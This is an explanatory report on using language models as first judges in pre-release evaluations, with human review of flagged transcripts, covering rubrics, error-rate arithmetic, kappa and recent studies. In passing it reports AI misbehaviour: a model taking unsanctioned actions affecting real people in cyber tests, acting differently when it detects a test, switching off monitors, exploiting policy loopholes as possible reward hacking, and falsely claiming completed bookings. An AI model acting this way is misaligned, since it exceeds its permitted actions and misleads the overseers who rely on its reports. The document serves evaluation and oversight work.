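# Automated Evaluation of Language Models with a Model as First Judge and Human Review of Flagged Outputs

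## What the tool does and how its parts fit together

Automated evaluation with a model as first judge is a way to test a language model before its release. Developers run the model being tested, called the target model, through thousands of test cases. A second language model, the judge, assesses what the target model wrote and did. People then review the cases that the judge flags and some that it does not. The full record of one test case, including the prompt, the replies, the tool calls and their results, is called a transcript. The judge works from a rubric, which is a written set of criteria with a scale. Its decision on one transcript under one criterion is called a verdict.

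A model judges the outputs first because evaluations now produce so much text. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Developers now also test agents, models that use tools over many steps, and the records are far longer. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, such tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, cite much larger runs, of 100 million to 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for a single task. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed one run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning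 paper from a brief. The run included almost 13 million tokens and 79 deployments of sub-agents, to which the lead agent delegated work. The sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who followed only the lead agent would have seen about a tenth of the text.

A final score is quicker to read than a transcript, but it leaves out why a model failed. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and tool faults. Mohl and colleagues report that one model refused about 30% of its tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. With only a pass rate, those refusals would look like inability.

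Release decisions still draw on this material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses pre-release tests to argue that the model lacks the more dangerous of two levels of chemical and biological capability, and it names the safeguards that accompany the release. Judge models supply some of this kind of evidence directly. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method, the company runs 2,300 simulated sessions per model and has a judge score behavior on roughly 30 dimensions. If the judge scores every session on every dimension, it produces about 69,000 verdicts per model.

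Language models have been commonly used as judges for only a few years. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had strong models compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4's preferences matched people's in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people matched one another. But the models were comparing short answers, which is much easier than finding one forbidden action in a long agent run. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" remains common, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, also use "scanner" and "autograder".

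### One transcript, from test case to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test case in which a frustrated customer wants a refund and the target model, acting as a support agent, has to handle the request. Another language model can play the customer. The test case specifies the starting conditions and what counts as success. Because a model's output varies between attempts, the developers run the case several times, and each attempt produces its own transcript.

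Code checks come first because they are fast, cheap and give the same answer every time. They check whether the target model verified the customer's identity, issued a refund of no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. Another check examines the database. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the test environment. The distinction matters because a model can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists, and the judge cannot tell whether the reservation exists if the transcript contains only the model's claim.

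Code is poor at detecting anything that people can phrase in more than one way. Dubois and colleagues wanted to find refusals in transcripts of hacking exercises and began by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few, but reading by hand then turned up clear refusals that contained none of the obvious keywords. In the refund case, code has the same difficulty checking whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and stuck to the policy it had looked up, so those questions go to the judge.

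What the judge receives, and what it returns, differs from tool to tool. A fairly complete design comes from CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which wanted to catch models cheating on its tests and could not review every transcript by hand. Its tool supplies a rubric with examples of what to include and exclude, the formatted transcript, and background that the transcript may lack, such as the original score and the intended solution. The judge answers in a fixed format: any categories that apply, a confidence from 1 to 10 for each, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models do this separately, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of 5 or more. Anthropic advises evaluators to consider a judge other than the model under test. (How to write the rubric is the subject of the next section.)

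If the judge reports no problem and the tool detects no sign that the verdict is unreliable, the verdict stands and nobody reads the transcript. If the judge reports a problem, the tool flags the transcript for human review. The judge may also abstain, giving no verdict and passing the case on. The tool's coverage is the share of cases in which the developers accept the judge's verdict without human review.

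Suppose the judge flags the refund transcript because the agent quoted a policy it never looked up. The reviewer reads the cited messages and the surrounding turns, then confirms that the output violates the criterion or overturns the flag. Mohl and colleagues regard this step as important because people often found no violation in transcripts that their judges had flagged. The right passage is hard to find in very long runs, so Pilditch and colleagues link every label in their reports to its source turn.

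The human decision replaces the judge's verdict, and the tool combines it with the code checks. Anthropic lists three ways to combine them: requiring every check to pass, requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold, or using a mixture of the two. A plain weighted total would be a strange choice here, because a refund to the wrong person should presumably fail the case even if the agent was kind.

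Reviewers' decisions can also be used to improve the rubric. When reviewers keep overturning flags for the same reason, the rubric is probably at fault. The judges that Mohl and colleagues tested on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research, misread part of the task because their instructions omitted the fact that the missing Python packages were intentional. Adding that fact to the rubric would spare reviewers from repeatedly correcting the same mistake. It would also change the judge somewhat, so the error rates that developers measured under the old wording may no longer hold.

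### Measuring the judge: an example

To see how much reading the tool saves and how many violations it misses, suppose a release test produces 10,000 transcripts and the judge applies one criterion to each. If the target model commits a violation in 200 of them, the base rate, meaning the share of transcripts that contain a violation, is 2%.

The judge's sensitivity is the share of violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged. This report uses illustrative values of 85% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity.

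| | Violation | Acceptable output | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 170 | 490 | 660 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,310 | 9,340 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 170 of the 200 violations (85%) and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs (5%), so reviewers receive 660 transcripts. Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain a violation, is therefore only 26%, even though the judge is right about 95% of acceptable outputs.

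Nothing has gone wrong in the arithmetic. Acceptable outputs outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group yields more flags than a high success rate on the small one. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the same judge, precision would be 81% at a base rate of 20% and about 3% at a base rate of 0.2%. A team that measures precision on a test set full of deliberate violations will therefore get a higher figure than it should expect in a real release test.

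Plain accuracy is also misleading. The judge in the example gives the right answer on 9,480 of 10,000 transcripts, or 94.8%, but a program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 98%.

At thirty pages per transcript, reading only the flagged ones still cuts the work from 300,000 pages to about 20,000. The 9,340 transcripts that nobody reads contain 30 violations, or about one in 311. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the violations are, since thirty attempts to disable a monitoring system are much more likely to delay a release than thirty curt replies to customers.

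Actual judges can do considerably worse than the one in this example. Mohl and colleagues tested a judge that looked for broken tools and found a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 89%. Their figures imply that only about one flag in six was right. They compared the judge with human reviewers, who they say may themselves have missed violations. The "200 violations" in the example is an invented number. In a real evaluation, developers know the true number only through reference labels, the expert decisions against which they test the judge, and those can also be wrong.

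The table also covers only one criterion. With 30 criteria, 95% specificity on each and independent errors, a faultless transcript would have a 79% chance of receiving at least one false flag. Errors on related criteria probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a specificity that seems adequate for one criterion can produce more false flags than reviewers can handle when there are many criteria.

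### Estimating a rate and finding serious failures

Developers want the tool to estimate how often the target model fails, so that they can compare it with an earlier model or with a limit they have set. They also want it to find any individual failure serious enough to change a decision by itself. These two goals call for different designs, rather than a single pass of the judge for both.

The number of flags is a poor guide to the violation rate. The judge in the example flags 6.6% of transcripts when the true rate is 2%. If people read all the flags and count only those they confirm, the estimate becomes 1.7%, which is closer but too low because they never see the 30 violations the judge missed. Flag counts are also unreliable for comparing models. If the next target model also fails in 2% of cases but writes in a way that lowers the judge's specificity to 94%, the flagged share rises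 to about 7.6%, and the new model looks worse even though its failure rate is the same.

Published reports contain shares of this kind. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and acted on it. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The gap is a reliable measure of the difference between the models only if the judge errs about equally on both.

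A sound estimate needs human decisions on a planned sample of all transcripts, including those the judge passed. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) treats the human rating as the quantity to estimate and the judge's rating as cheap supporting data. The judge rates everything, and people rate a subset chosen with probabilities the developers fix in advance. In one of Kim's calculations, the judge's ratings account for 70% of the variation in human ratings, and 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 judge ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. If the judge's ratings had no predictive power, adding them would not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

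A representative sample is of little use when researchers are searching for serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by AISI. Even one such run would have been worth finding, whatever the average looked like. With Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, researchers describe the situations that worry them, an auditor model acts these out with the target model, and a judge scores the conversations and surfaces the most concerning for human review. Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The share of bad transcripts in such a set depends on the researchers' choice of situations as well as the model, so it does not measure the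 failure rate in ordinary use.

The threshold for a flag should also depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Suppose the developers make the judge in the example flag transcripts more readily, so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 85%. It then flags 1,660 transcripts and misses 10 violations instead of 30. Reviewers read 1,000 more transcripts and find 20 more violations, or one for every 50 extra transcripts. That may be worth the effort when looking for dangerous actions. It is a poor use of expert time when estimating the failure rate, because reading a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the whole set would give the developers far more information about that rate.

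One batch of transcripts can serve both purposes if the developers record how each transcript reached a reviewer. Mohl and colleagues drew flagged and unflagged transcripts separately from each benchmark, aiming for 25 of each, because a random draw would have contained too few violations to learn from. They then weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented in the full set. Without this weighting, the high share of flagged transcripts would have made violations look more common than they were.

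## Writing the checks and the judge's instructions

A failure rate and a list of serious failures both depend on how developers word the checks. Developers usually start with requirements in ordinary language, such as "keep replies short" or "follow the refund policy". They then have to choose whether a program, a judge or an expert will check each one.

### Sorting the requirements

Code should test whatever it can test exactly, including format, tool calls that the target model must never make, and changes of state, such as a new entry in a refunds database. The judge should assess requirements that depend on the meaning of a passage. Experts should assess those that require specialist knowledge or a decision about whose interests come first. Anthropic similarly recommends using code wherever possible, a model where code is not enough, and people mainly to validate the results.

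For the refund agent from the previous section, the sorting might look like this:

| Requirement | Checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replies stay under 200 words | Code | A program counts exactly; people and models estimate |
| The agent never calls the tool that deletes accounts | Code | The call is either in the log or not |
| The database shows one refund, for the right order | Code | The evidence lies outside the conversation |
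| The agent does not invent policy | Judge | The wording varies, but the transcript holds both the claim and the policy text |
| The agent does not pressure the customer to give up | Judge | Pressure has no fixed wording |
| Statements about consumer law are correct | Expert | The reader needs legal knowledge |
| The agent uses exceptions to the policy properly | Expert | The company has to decide what it meant to allow |

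A program tests exactly what the programmer wrote, which may not be the requirement. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool to build checks for a model that extracted the names of people and things from tweets. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to extract nothing from "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same program, which looked for the "#" character, so its results matched one person's grades and not the other's. More grading would not have helped, because every version of the program that the tool generated made the same mistake.

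Exact matching can also reject correct answers. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research, the scoring code rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. Anthropic also warns against requiring tool calls in a fixed order, since agents often find valid routes that nobody planned for, and advises developers to grade the result instead. Safety tests are an exception, because the steps themselves can be a violation, as when the target model switches off a monitor on the way to a perfect result.

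Developers can also send too much to the judge. Hamel Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, tried an Anthropic plugin that helps people build evaluations, using conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. The plugin built a single check for transferring callers, and it covered four failures:

- asking for confirmation more than once, or not at all
- speaking between the caller's consent and the transfer
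- speaking during or after the transfer
- describing the mechanics aloud, for example by saying "triggering"

Husain would have left only the confirmation to a judge and tested the rest with code. Code is best suited to checking for speech during or after the transfer, because a program can look for any text that follows the tool call. It is less suited to checking for mentions of the mechanics, because a word list would catch "triggering" but miss a paraphrase.

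A requirement is suitable for a judge only if a violation can appear in the transcript and a reader can confirm it there. Mohl and colleagues set these two conditions in their study of benchmark transcripts and ruled out eight of the 30 items on a published checklist. Three of the eight concerned the final state of a system, which a transcript often leaves out. Developers can sometimes fix this by adding the missing evidence, such as a list of database changes, to the end of the transcript.

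A possible violation can also be visible but impossible to confirm. In one hacking exercise, the target model used a secret key that it had never looked up during the run. Anyone could read the key, but neither the judges nor the human reviewer could decide whether using it was cheating or fair use of public knowledge. Someone had to decide what the exercise allowed, because a better prompt for the judge would not have settled the question.

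### Turning a vague criterion into a rubric

Suppose the refund agent is required to "be accurate about policy", and it quotes a real rule from memory. One reviewer might fail it and another might pass it. The requirement would therefore fail Anthropic's test of a good task, which is that two experts working separately would reach the same pass/fail verdict. A narrower wording settles the disagreement by requiring every statement the agent makes about policy to rest on policy text it retrieved earlier in the same transcript.

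The next step is to describe the levels of severity. Mohl and colleagues used a template that runs from 0, for no evidence, to 3, for a clear violation that changes the result of the test. Adapted to the refund agent, with a "cannot tell" option added, it could read:

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a violation | The agent says "about two weeks", and the retrieved text says 14 days |
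| 1 | Possible violation, inconclusive evidence | The agent says sale items are "usually final", and the retrieved text mentions only clearance items |
| 2 | Clear violation, no effect on the outcome | The agent cites a 30-day limit it never looked up, then issues the refund anyway |
| 3 | Clear violation that changed the outcome | The agent cites the same limit and refuses the refund |
| Cannot tell | The judge lacks something it needs | The retrieved policy text breaks off halfway |

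Severity 1 and "cannot tell" are easy to confuse. Severity 1 means the judge has all the material, but it is ambiguous. "Cannot tell" means part of the material is missing, so the remedy is to supply it. Anthropic recommends giving the judge an option of this kind ("Unknown") so that it does not invent a verdict when it has too little information.

The template uses one scale for both strength of evidence and severity of harm, which is a weakness in release tests. Scores rise from 0 to 2 as the evidence gets stronger, then from 2 to 3 as the harm gets greater, so ambiguous evidence of something very dangerous scores only 1. Mohl and colleagues flagged transcripts that scored 2 or higher, a threshold that would leave such a case unread. For criteria about dangerous actions, developers should probably also flag transcripts that score 1, or ask the judge to rate evidence and harm separately.

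Examples of acceptable behavior are most useful when they look like violations. Such examples make up much of the published prompt for the judge that searched for broken tools. If a search returns no results, or the command line reports that a file does not exist, the tool has worked correctly. However, the prompt lists "permission denied" from the command line as a sign of a working tool, while its description of severity 2 treats a single permission error as enough for that score, so a judge could defend scoring the error either way. Somebody other than the author should check the finished rubric for contradictions like this.

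Vague quantities cause similar trouble. In their rubric for human reviewers, Mohl and colleagues counted a task as vulnerable if guessing could produce "meaningful pass rates". In the judge's version they set the threshold at 10%, which is arbitrary but gives every run of the judge the same threshold.

The judge also needs background that a human reviewer would pick up without being told. For the refund agent, this includes the policy in force on the test date, the tools the agent had, and the fact that another model is playing the customer. On a benchmark of customer service conversations, one judge in the Mohl study gave severity 3 to a harmless exchange about an order number because it mistook the conversation for a leak of privileged information. On another benchmark, a change in formatting led a judge to treat its own instructions as part of the test question. Clear markers around the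 transcript should prevent this. If the judge receives the correct answer, the prompt should state that the target model did not have it.

Worked examples can give the judge much of this background. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an earlier guide by Husain, reproduces a judge prompt for a tool that turns plain English into database queries. The prompt contains a description of the query language, some guidelines and three examples, each with a query, an expert's written critique and a verdict of good or bad. In one critique, the expert explains that a query for the slowest trace fails because it never groups the results by trace, so it returns a maximum duration but no trace. This explanation is far more useful to a judge than the verdict alone. The faults Husain sees most often in such prompts are missing or very short critiques, examples that lack the context an expert would have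 used, and examples that are too alike.

### What the judge should return

Like CAISI's judges, this one should answer in a fixed format that points to the relevant messages. The prompt should ask for the explanation before the verdict, as Husain's does. For an invented refund transcript, the output might be:

| Field | Judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Policy statements rest on retrieved policy text |
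| Evidence | Message 9, agent: "Our policy doesn't allow refunds after 30 days." |
| Related evidence | Message 6, the only policy lookup: the result covers delivery times |
| Explanation | The agent stated a time limit that no retrieved text supports, then refused the refund |
| Verdict | Violation |
| Severity | 3 |
| Missing context | None |
| Reason for escalation | The unsupported statement cost the customer a refund; check whether the 30-day limit exists |

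The message numbers also let a program confirm that the quoted words occur in the cited message, which catches invented quotations. The program can reject contradictory answers too, such as a severity of 3 with a verdict of "no violation". The reviewer still has to check whether the judge interpreted genuine quotations correctly.

The reason for escalation should have its own field because it does not always follow from the severity. A transcript may need human review because the violation is serious, because evidence is missing, or because the target model did something the rubric does not mention. A reviewer would handle each case differently. Some tools also have the judge give a confidence score, and a later section covers how far to trust it.

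### Choosing a scoring format

Pass/fail is the simplest format, and *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* argues strongly for starting with it. It objects that nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, so people use the numbers differently and a team can't act on a dashboard full of them. Having to choose between pass and fail forces the expert to say what matters, and the written critique records the detail that the verdict leaves out.

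Some failures are worse than others. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that verifies the customer and then fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. In a release test, severity also affects which transcripts people should read first. The 0-to-3 scale is a reasonable compromise as long as each level has its own description and a fixed cutoff converts the score to pass or fail. Without those descriptions, it would have the same faults as the 1-to-5 scale.

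Adding more levels to a scoring scale does not guarantee finer judgment. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judges score four answers to each question from 1 to 10. When the judge scored each answer once, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie. Averaging eight scores per answer cut the ties to 4.5%.

In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two outputs and picks the better one. This works well for comparing two versions of a model, and it doesn't require defining score levels. It is a poor basis for a release decision because the judge will pick a winner even when both answers are dangerous. Judges also tend to favor an answer because of its position, so developers should run each pair in both orders.

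Reference-based scoring gives the judge a known correct answer to compare with the output, and it works very well where such an answer exists. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave judges 600 difficult exam questions, a model's answers and the verified solutions. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and even the worst combination of model and settings reached 92.7%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 items the researchers took as correct whatever verdict at least 90% of the judge designs had given, so accuracy there partly measures agreement among judges. Most questions about behavior, however, have no single correct answer. A reference solution for the refund conversation would describe one good way to handle it, and a judge that followed it too closely would penalize other good ones.

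Developers must also decide how many criteria to put in one call. Anthropic suggests a separate judge for each dimension. Mohl and colleagues came to a similar view after one judge's reasoning became confused when it had to assess both whether a task was easy to guess and whether the target model had tried to guess. Three of the nine practitioners in the study by Shankar and colleagues also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while grading and wanted to grade one criterion at a time.

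None of this is a controlled comparison. Separate calls are also expensive. With 10,000 transcripts and 30 criteria, one call per criterion means 300,000 calls instead of 10,000, and each call must process the whole transcript again. Developers can reasonably use a separate call for each criterion that could change a release decision and group the minor ones, provided that they test the grouped judge on each criterion.

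### What the 2026 comparisons measured

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured how much a judge's scores depend on its design. They combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four number scales into 120 judge designs. Each design rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

On average, a design's mean rating differed from the human mean by only 0.11 points on a 7-point scale. Ratings of individual sentences were off by about half a point. The means were closer because errors in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. A judge can therefore be good enough to estimate an average but unreliable on a particular case.

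Changing only the number scale moved the average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the scale that ran from −3 to 3. The researchers think the judges took zero to mean "neutral", when it was the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Without that scale, the choice of numbers moved toxicity ratings by 0.07 points on average. Longer prompts that described each level reduced the problem, which is a good reason to describe the levels in any rubric.

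On the exam questions, prompt detail barely changed the judges' accuracy but changed the kind of mistakes they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At the average error rate, a judge gets about 21 of the 600 items wrong, so it would wrongly accept about 17 answers with the shortest prompt and about 11 with the longest. The researchers recommend minimal prompts and cheap settings because accuracy hardly drops. That advice fits a quality survey better than a search for dangerous behavior, where accepting a bad output usually does more harm than questioning a good one.

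The choice of judge model mattered most. On questions where nearly all the designs agreed, some models erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones. On the 47 most ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time. No model was best throughout. One came first in four of the toxicity designs and ninth in two others. Averaging the ratings of three models cut the deviation from human ratings by a little over a third. Having the judge reason less before its verdict had almost no effect on accuracy or leniency, although that may not hold for a transcript of several hundred messages.

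Lail and Markham looked for cheap ways to improve a judge. They used 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three worse ones, and counted a success only when the judge scored the correct answer above all three others. With a general prompt, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of the questions. Adding one sentence about what mattered for that type of question raised the success rate by 3.0 points at almost no cost. Averaging eight scores raised it by 9.8 points at five times the cost. The best result with both changes was 85.8%, from a smaller and cheaper class of model.

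The extra sentence helped most in mathematics, where it added 12 points. It had no measurable effect on questions about following exact formatting instructions. The judge started at only 34% on these, and averaging eight scores raised that to just under 50%. Code should check these formatting requirements instead.

Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge a previously scored answer to a different question. This improved results by one or two points when they used a single score, but not when they averaged eight. Other kinds of examples may still help, because theirs had a score but no critique and came from unrelated questions chosen at random. In the other study, longer prompts with more examples improved agreement with people on toxicity but not on sentiment, where agreement was already very high.

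Both studies used short texts, and no comparison of this size exists for long agent transcripts. The safest lesson is that developers comparing two target models should keep the judge model, prompt and rating scale fixed, because together these make up the measuring instrument. If they change the judge between releases, they should also run the new judge on the old transcripts.

### Reading outputs before fixing the criteria

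People need criteria to grade outputs, but in practice they find out what they want partly by reading them, so grading changes the criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift."

As participants saw more outputs, some added criteria for kinds of bad output they had not imagined, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. One of them also admitted to failing some outputs just to be consistent with earlier grades, without thinking they were bad. A participant who had started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

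The study was small, its participants volunteered through Twitter, and the model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now very old. But the problem still occurs. When Husain tried Anthropic's plugin in September 2026, it suggested several possible failures and prompted him to choose one for a check straight away. He and a colleague had not yet read the conversations, so they didn't know whether the recommended failure was common or even real. Later the plugin showed them totals and prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently, which they could not answer without seeing the cases. Husain did credit it with finding problems that other automatic tools had missed. That suggests it would be useful to have a model propose possible failures, then have experts read the transcripts before anyone writes a check. The plugin's author told Husain that he would update it in response.

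*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* suggests that an expert begin with about 30 outputs and continue until no new kinds of failure appear. But if serious violations occur in 2% of transcripts, 30 random ones have a 55% chance of containing none. Developers of release tests should therefore also select or provoke transcripts that are likely to contain failures.

Criteria drift can also be dangerous, though this matters less in product development. Changing "all proper nouns" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model can manage. A release test exists partly to prevent lowering the standard in this way. The person who changes a criterion should record the reason, which should be one that would still hold if the model had passed.

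Lail and Markham instead fixed their criteria before collecting any data, so that they could not adjust them to improve the results. Developers can combine the two approaches by using different transcripts for each. Experts can read and argue over an early batch, revise the rubric, and regrade that batch under the final wording. The developers then freeze the rubric before they score the release run. If that run reveals a new kind of failure, they can add a criterion, but they have to apply it to every transcript and report that they added it late.

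### An airline booking outside the rubric

Even a rubric based on careful reading covers only the behavior that somebody has seen or imagined. A well-known example is a task in τ2-bench, a benchmark in which the target model acts as a service agent. A distressed customer wants to change a basic economy flight, but the airline's policy forbids changes to such tickets, and the model passes only if it refuses.

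Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the ticket first, at extra cost to the customer, and then changing the flight. The policy let any passenger change cabin class, and it let passengers in higher classes change their flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents this as a legitimate solution that the benchmark scored as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it.

Anthropic is more ambivalent in the model's system card, which describes a second route. The model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Anthropic calls both routes loopholes and says they led to an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. It also concedes in the announcement that in other settings a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

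So a customer could see the same transcript as excellent service while the airline saw it as evasion. Even a careful judge could not have settled this, because the policy did not say whether the airline objected to all changes or only to free ones. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic also advised against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

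Developers can tell the judge how to handle unexpected solutions, even though they cannot list them all in advance. Mohl and colleagues instructed one of their judges to always flag a transcript in which the target model seemed to succeed by working around the intended path. A similar rule here would have sent the booking to a person instead of failing it automatically. That person would need the authority to say what the airline wants, and the answer should go into the policy as well as the rubric so that the next target model has it.

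## Testing the judge against expert labels

A judge can misapply even a careful rubric. To check for this, developers compare the judge's verdicts with the labels experts give a sample of transcripts under the same rubric. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists a lack of human validation among the common faults of evaluations.

### Collecting the labels

Experts should score each transcript alone and without seeing the judge's verdict. Otherwise the verdict may sway them, and the judge will look better than it is. (A later section covers how judges influence the people who review their work.)

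*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes one workable design. Physicians graded five models' answers to each of 3,800 medical questions. Ten physicians graded the same 200 questions, which showed how far they agreed. Two physicians graded each of the other questions, and a third also graded it if any answer lacked a majority. The extra grades settled 2,537 of 2,770 open cases. The researchers excluded the 374 of 19,000 answers that still had no majority from the comparison. Excluding disputed answers makes the judge's task easier, so developers who do this should report how many they dropped.

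A majority vote settles the label but doesn't show why the experts disagreed. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, built an AI examiner that questions students in a typed chat. They independently graded ten of its transcripts without seeing the machine's grades, and gave the same grade on six. On one transcript they were two grades apart, partly because they disagreed about whether to average the parts of the exam or follow the stated policy of going by the weakest part. Applying one rule throughout halved their disagreement. The rest came from differences in how strictly they treated answers that students gave only after prompting.

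Experts should discuss disputed cases after labeling them, and fix the rubric if it caused the dispute. Developers should also keep the original labels, because they show how much agreement developers can expect from the judge.

### Keeping development and test transcripts apart

Developers need two sets of labeled transcripts. They use the development set to find the judge's mistakes and improve its prompt. They then freeze the judge, including its model, prompt, settings and flag threshold, and run it on the test set. If they read the test errors and adjust the prompt again, they need a new test set.

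The split should be by task. Ten attempts at the same refund case resemble one another, so putting five in each set would let developers tune the prompt to a case that reappears in the test. Mohl and colleagues used two benchmarks in both sets but never put the same task in both. They also used three benchmarks only in the test set, which showed how the judges handled unfamiliar material.

Real violations are often too rare to develop a judge on, so Mohl and colleagues planted some. For one criterion, they gave target models the correct answers in advance. Many of the models still did the task honestly, and some failed it, so their transcripts contained little for a judge to find. When the researchers told the target model to reveal that it had the answer, the judges almost always noticed. Real violations are seldom so obvious, and measuring a judge on planted ones would probably overstate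 its sensitivity, so the researchers were right to use these transcripts only for development.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest result to report is raw agreement, the share of transcripts on which the judge and the experts gave the same verdict. This is the same as accuracy, so it is misleading when violations are rare.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

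kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual flagging rate but ignored the content. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the judge flags 6.6% and the true violation rate is 2%. By chance, both raters would say "violation" on 0.13% of transcripts and "acceptable" on 91.53%, for a total of 91.66%. Observed agreement is 94.8%, so kappa is (0.9480 − 0.9166) ÷ (1 − 0.9166), or 0.38. Kappa is clearly a better measure than raw agreement for a judge that never flags anything, since that judge has a raw agreement of 98% but a kappa of 0.

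But kappa still combines missed violations and false flags in one number. Compare the judge in the example with an invented second judge that is much more reluctant to flag:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations caught, out of 200 | 170 | 60 |
| Acceptable outputs wrongly flagged, out of 9,800 | 490 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 30% |
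| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |

The first judge misses 30 violations and the second misses 140, yet the two have the same kappa and the second has higher raw agreement. Only sensitivity and specificity show the difference that matters for a release decision.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. The physicians in the German study agreed on 89% of the answers from one small model and 83% of those from a larger one, but kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 versus 0.66). Few of the small model's answers were correct, so the physicians would have agreed on most of them by chance.

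Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where judges choose between two chatbot answers, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 points below its raw agreement. For example, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement alone doesn't explain a gap that large, because 85% agreement with two equally common verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties, while kappa seems to include them, which probably explains part of the gap.

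The same study gives good reason not to choose a judge by its rank on a public benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize objectively correct answers. Developers need to test candidate judges on their own criteria and kinds of transcript.

### Reconstructing a check of 270 responses

Published validation figures can be hard to interpret even when they look complete. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, collected 1,440 responses to harmful requests in English and Hausa, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each was safe. Experts then labeled 270 of them. Said and Sani report 86.7% agreement, 94.4% precision, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. They take the false negative rate to mean that the judge missed one violation in ten.

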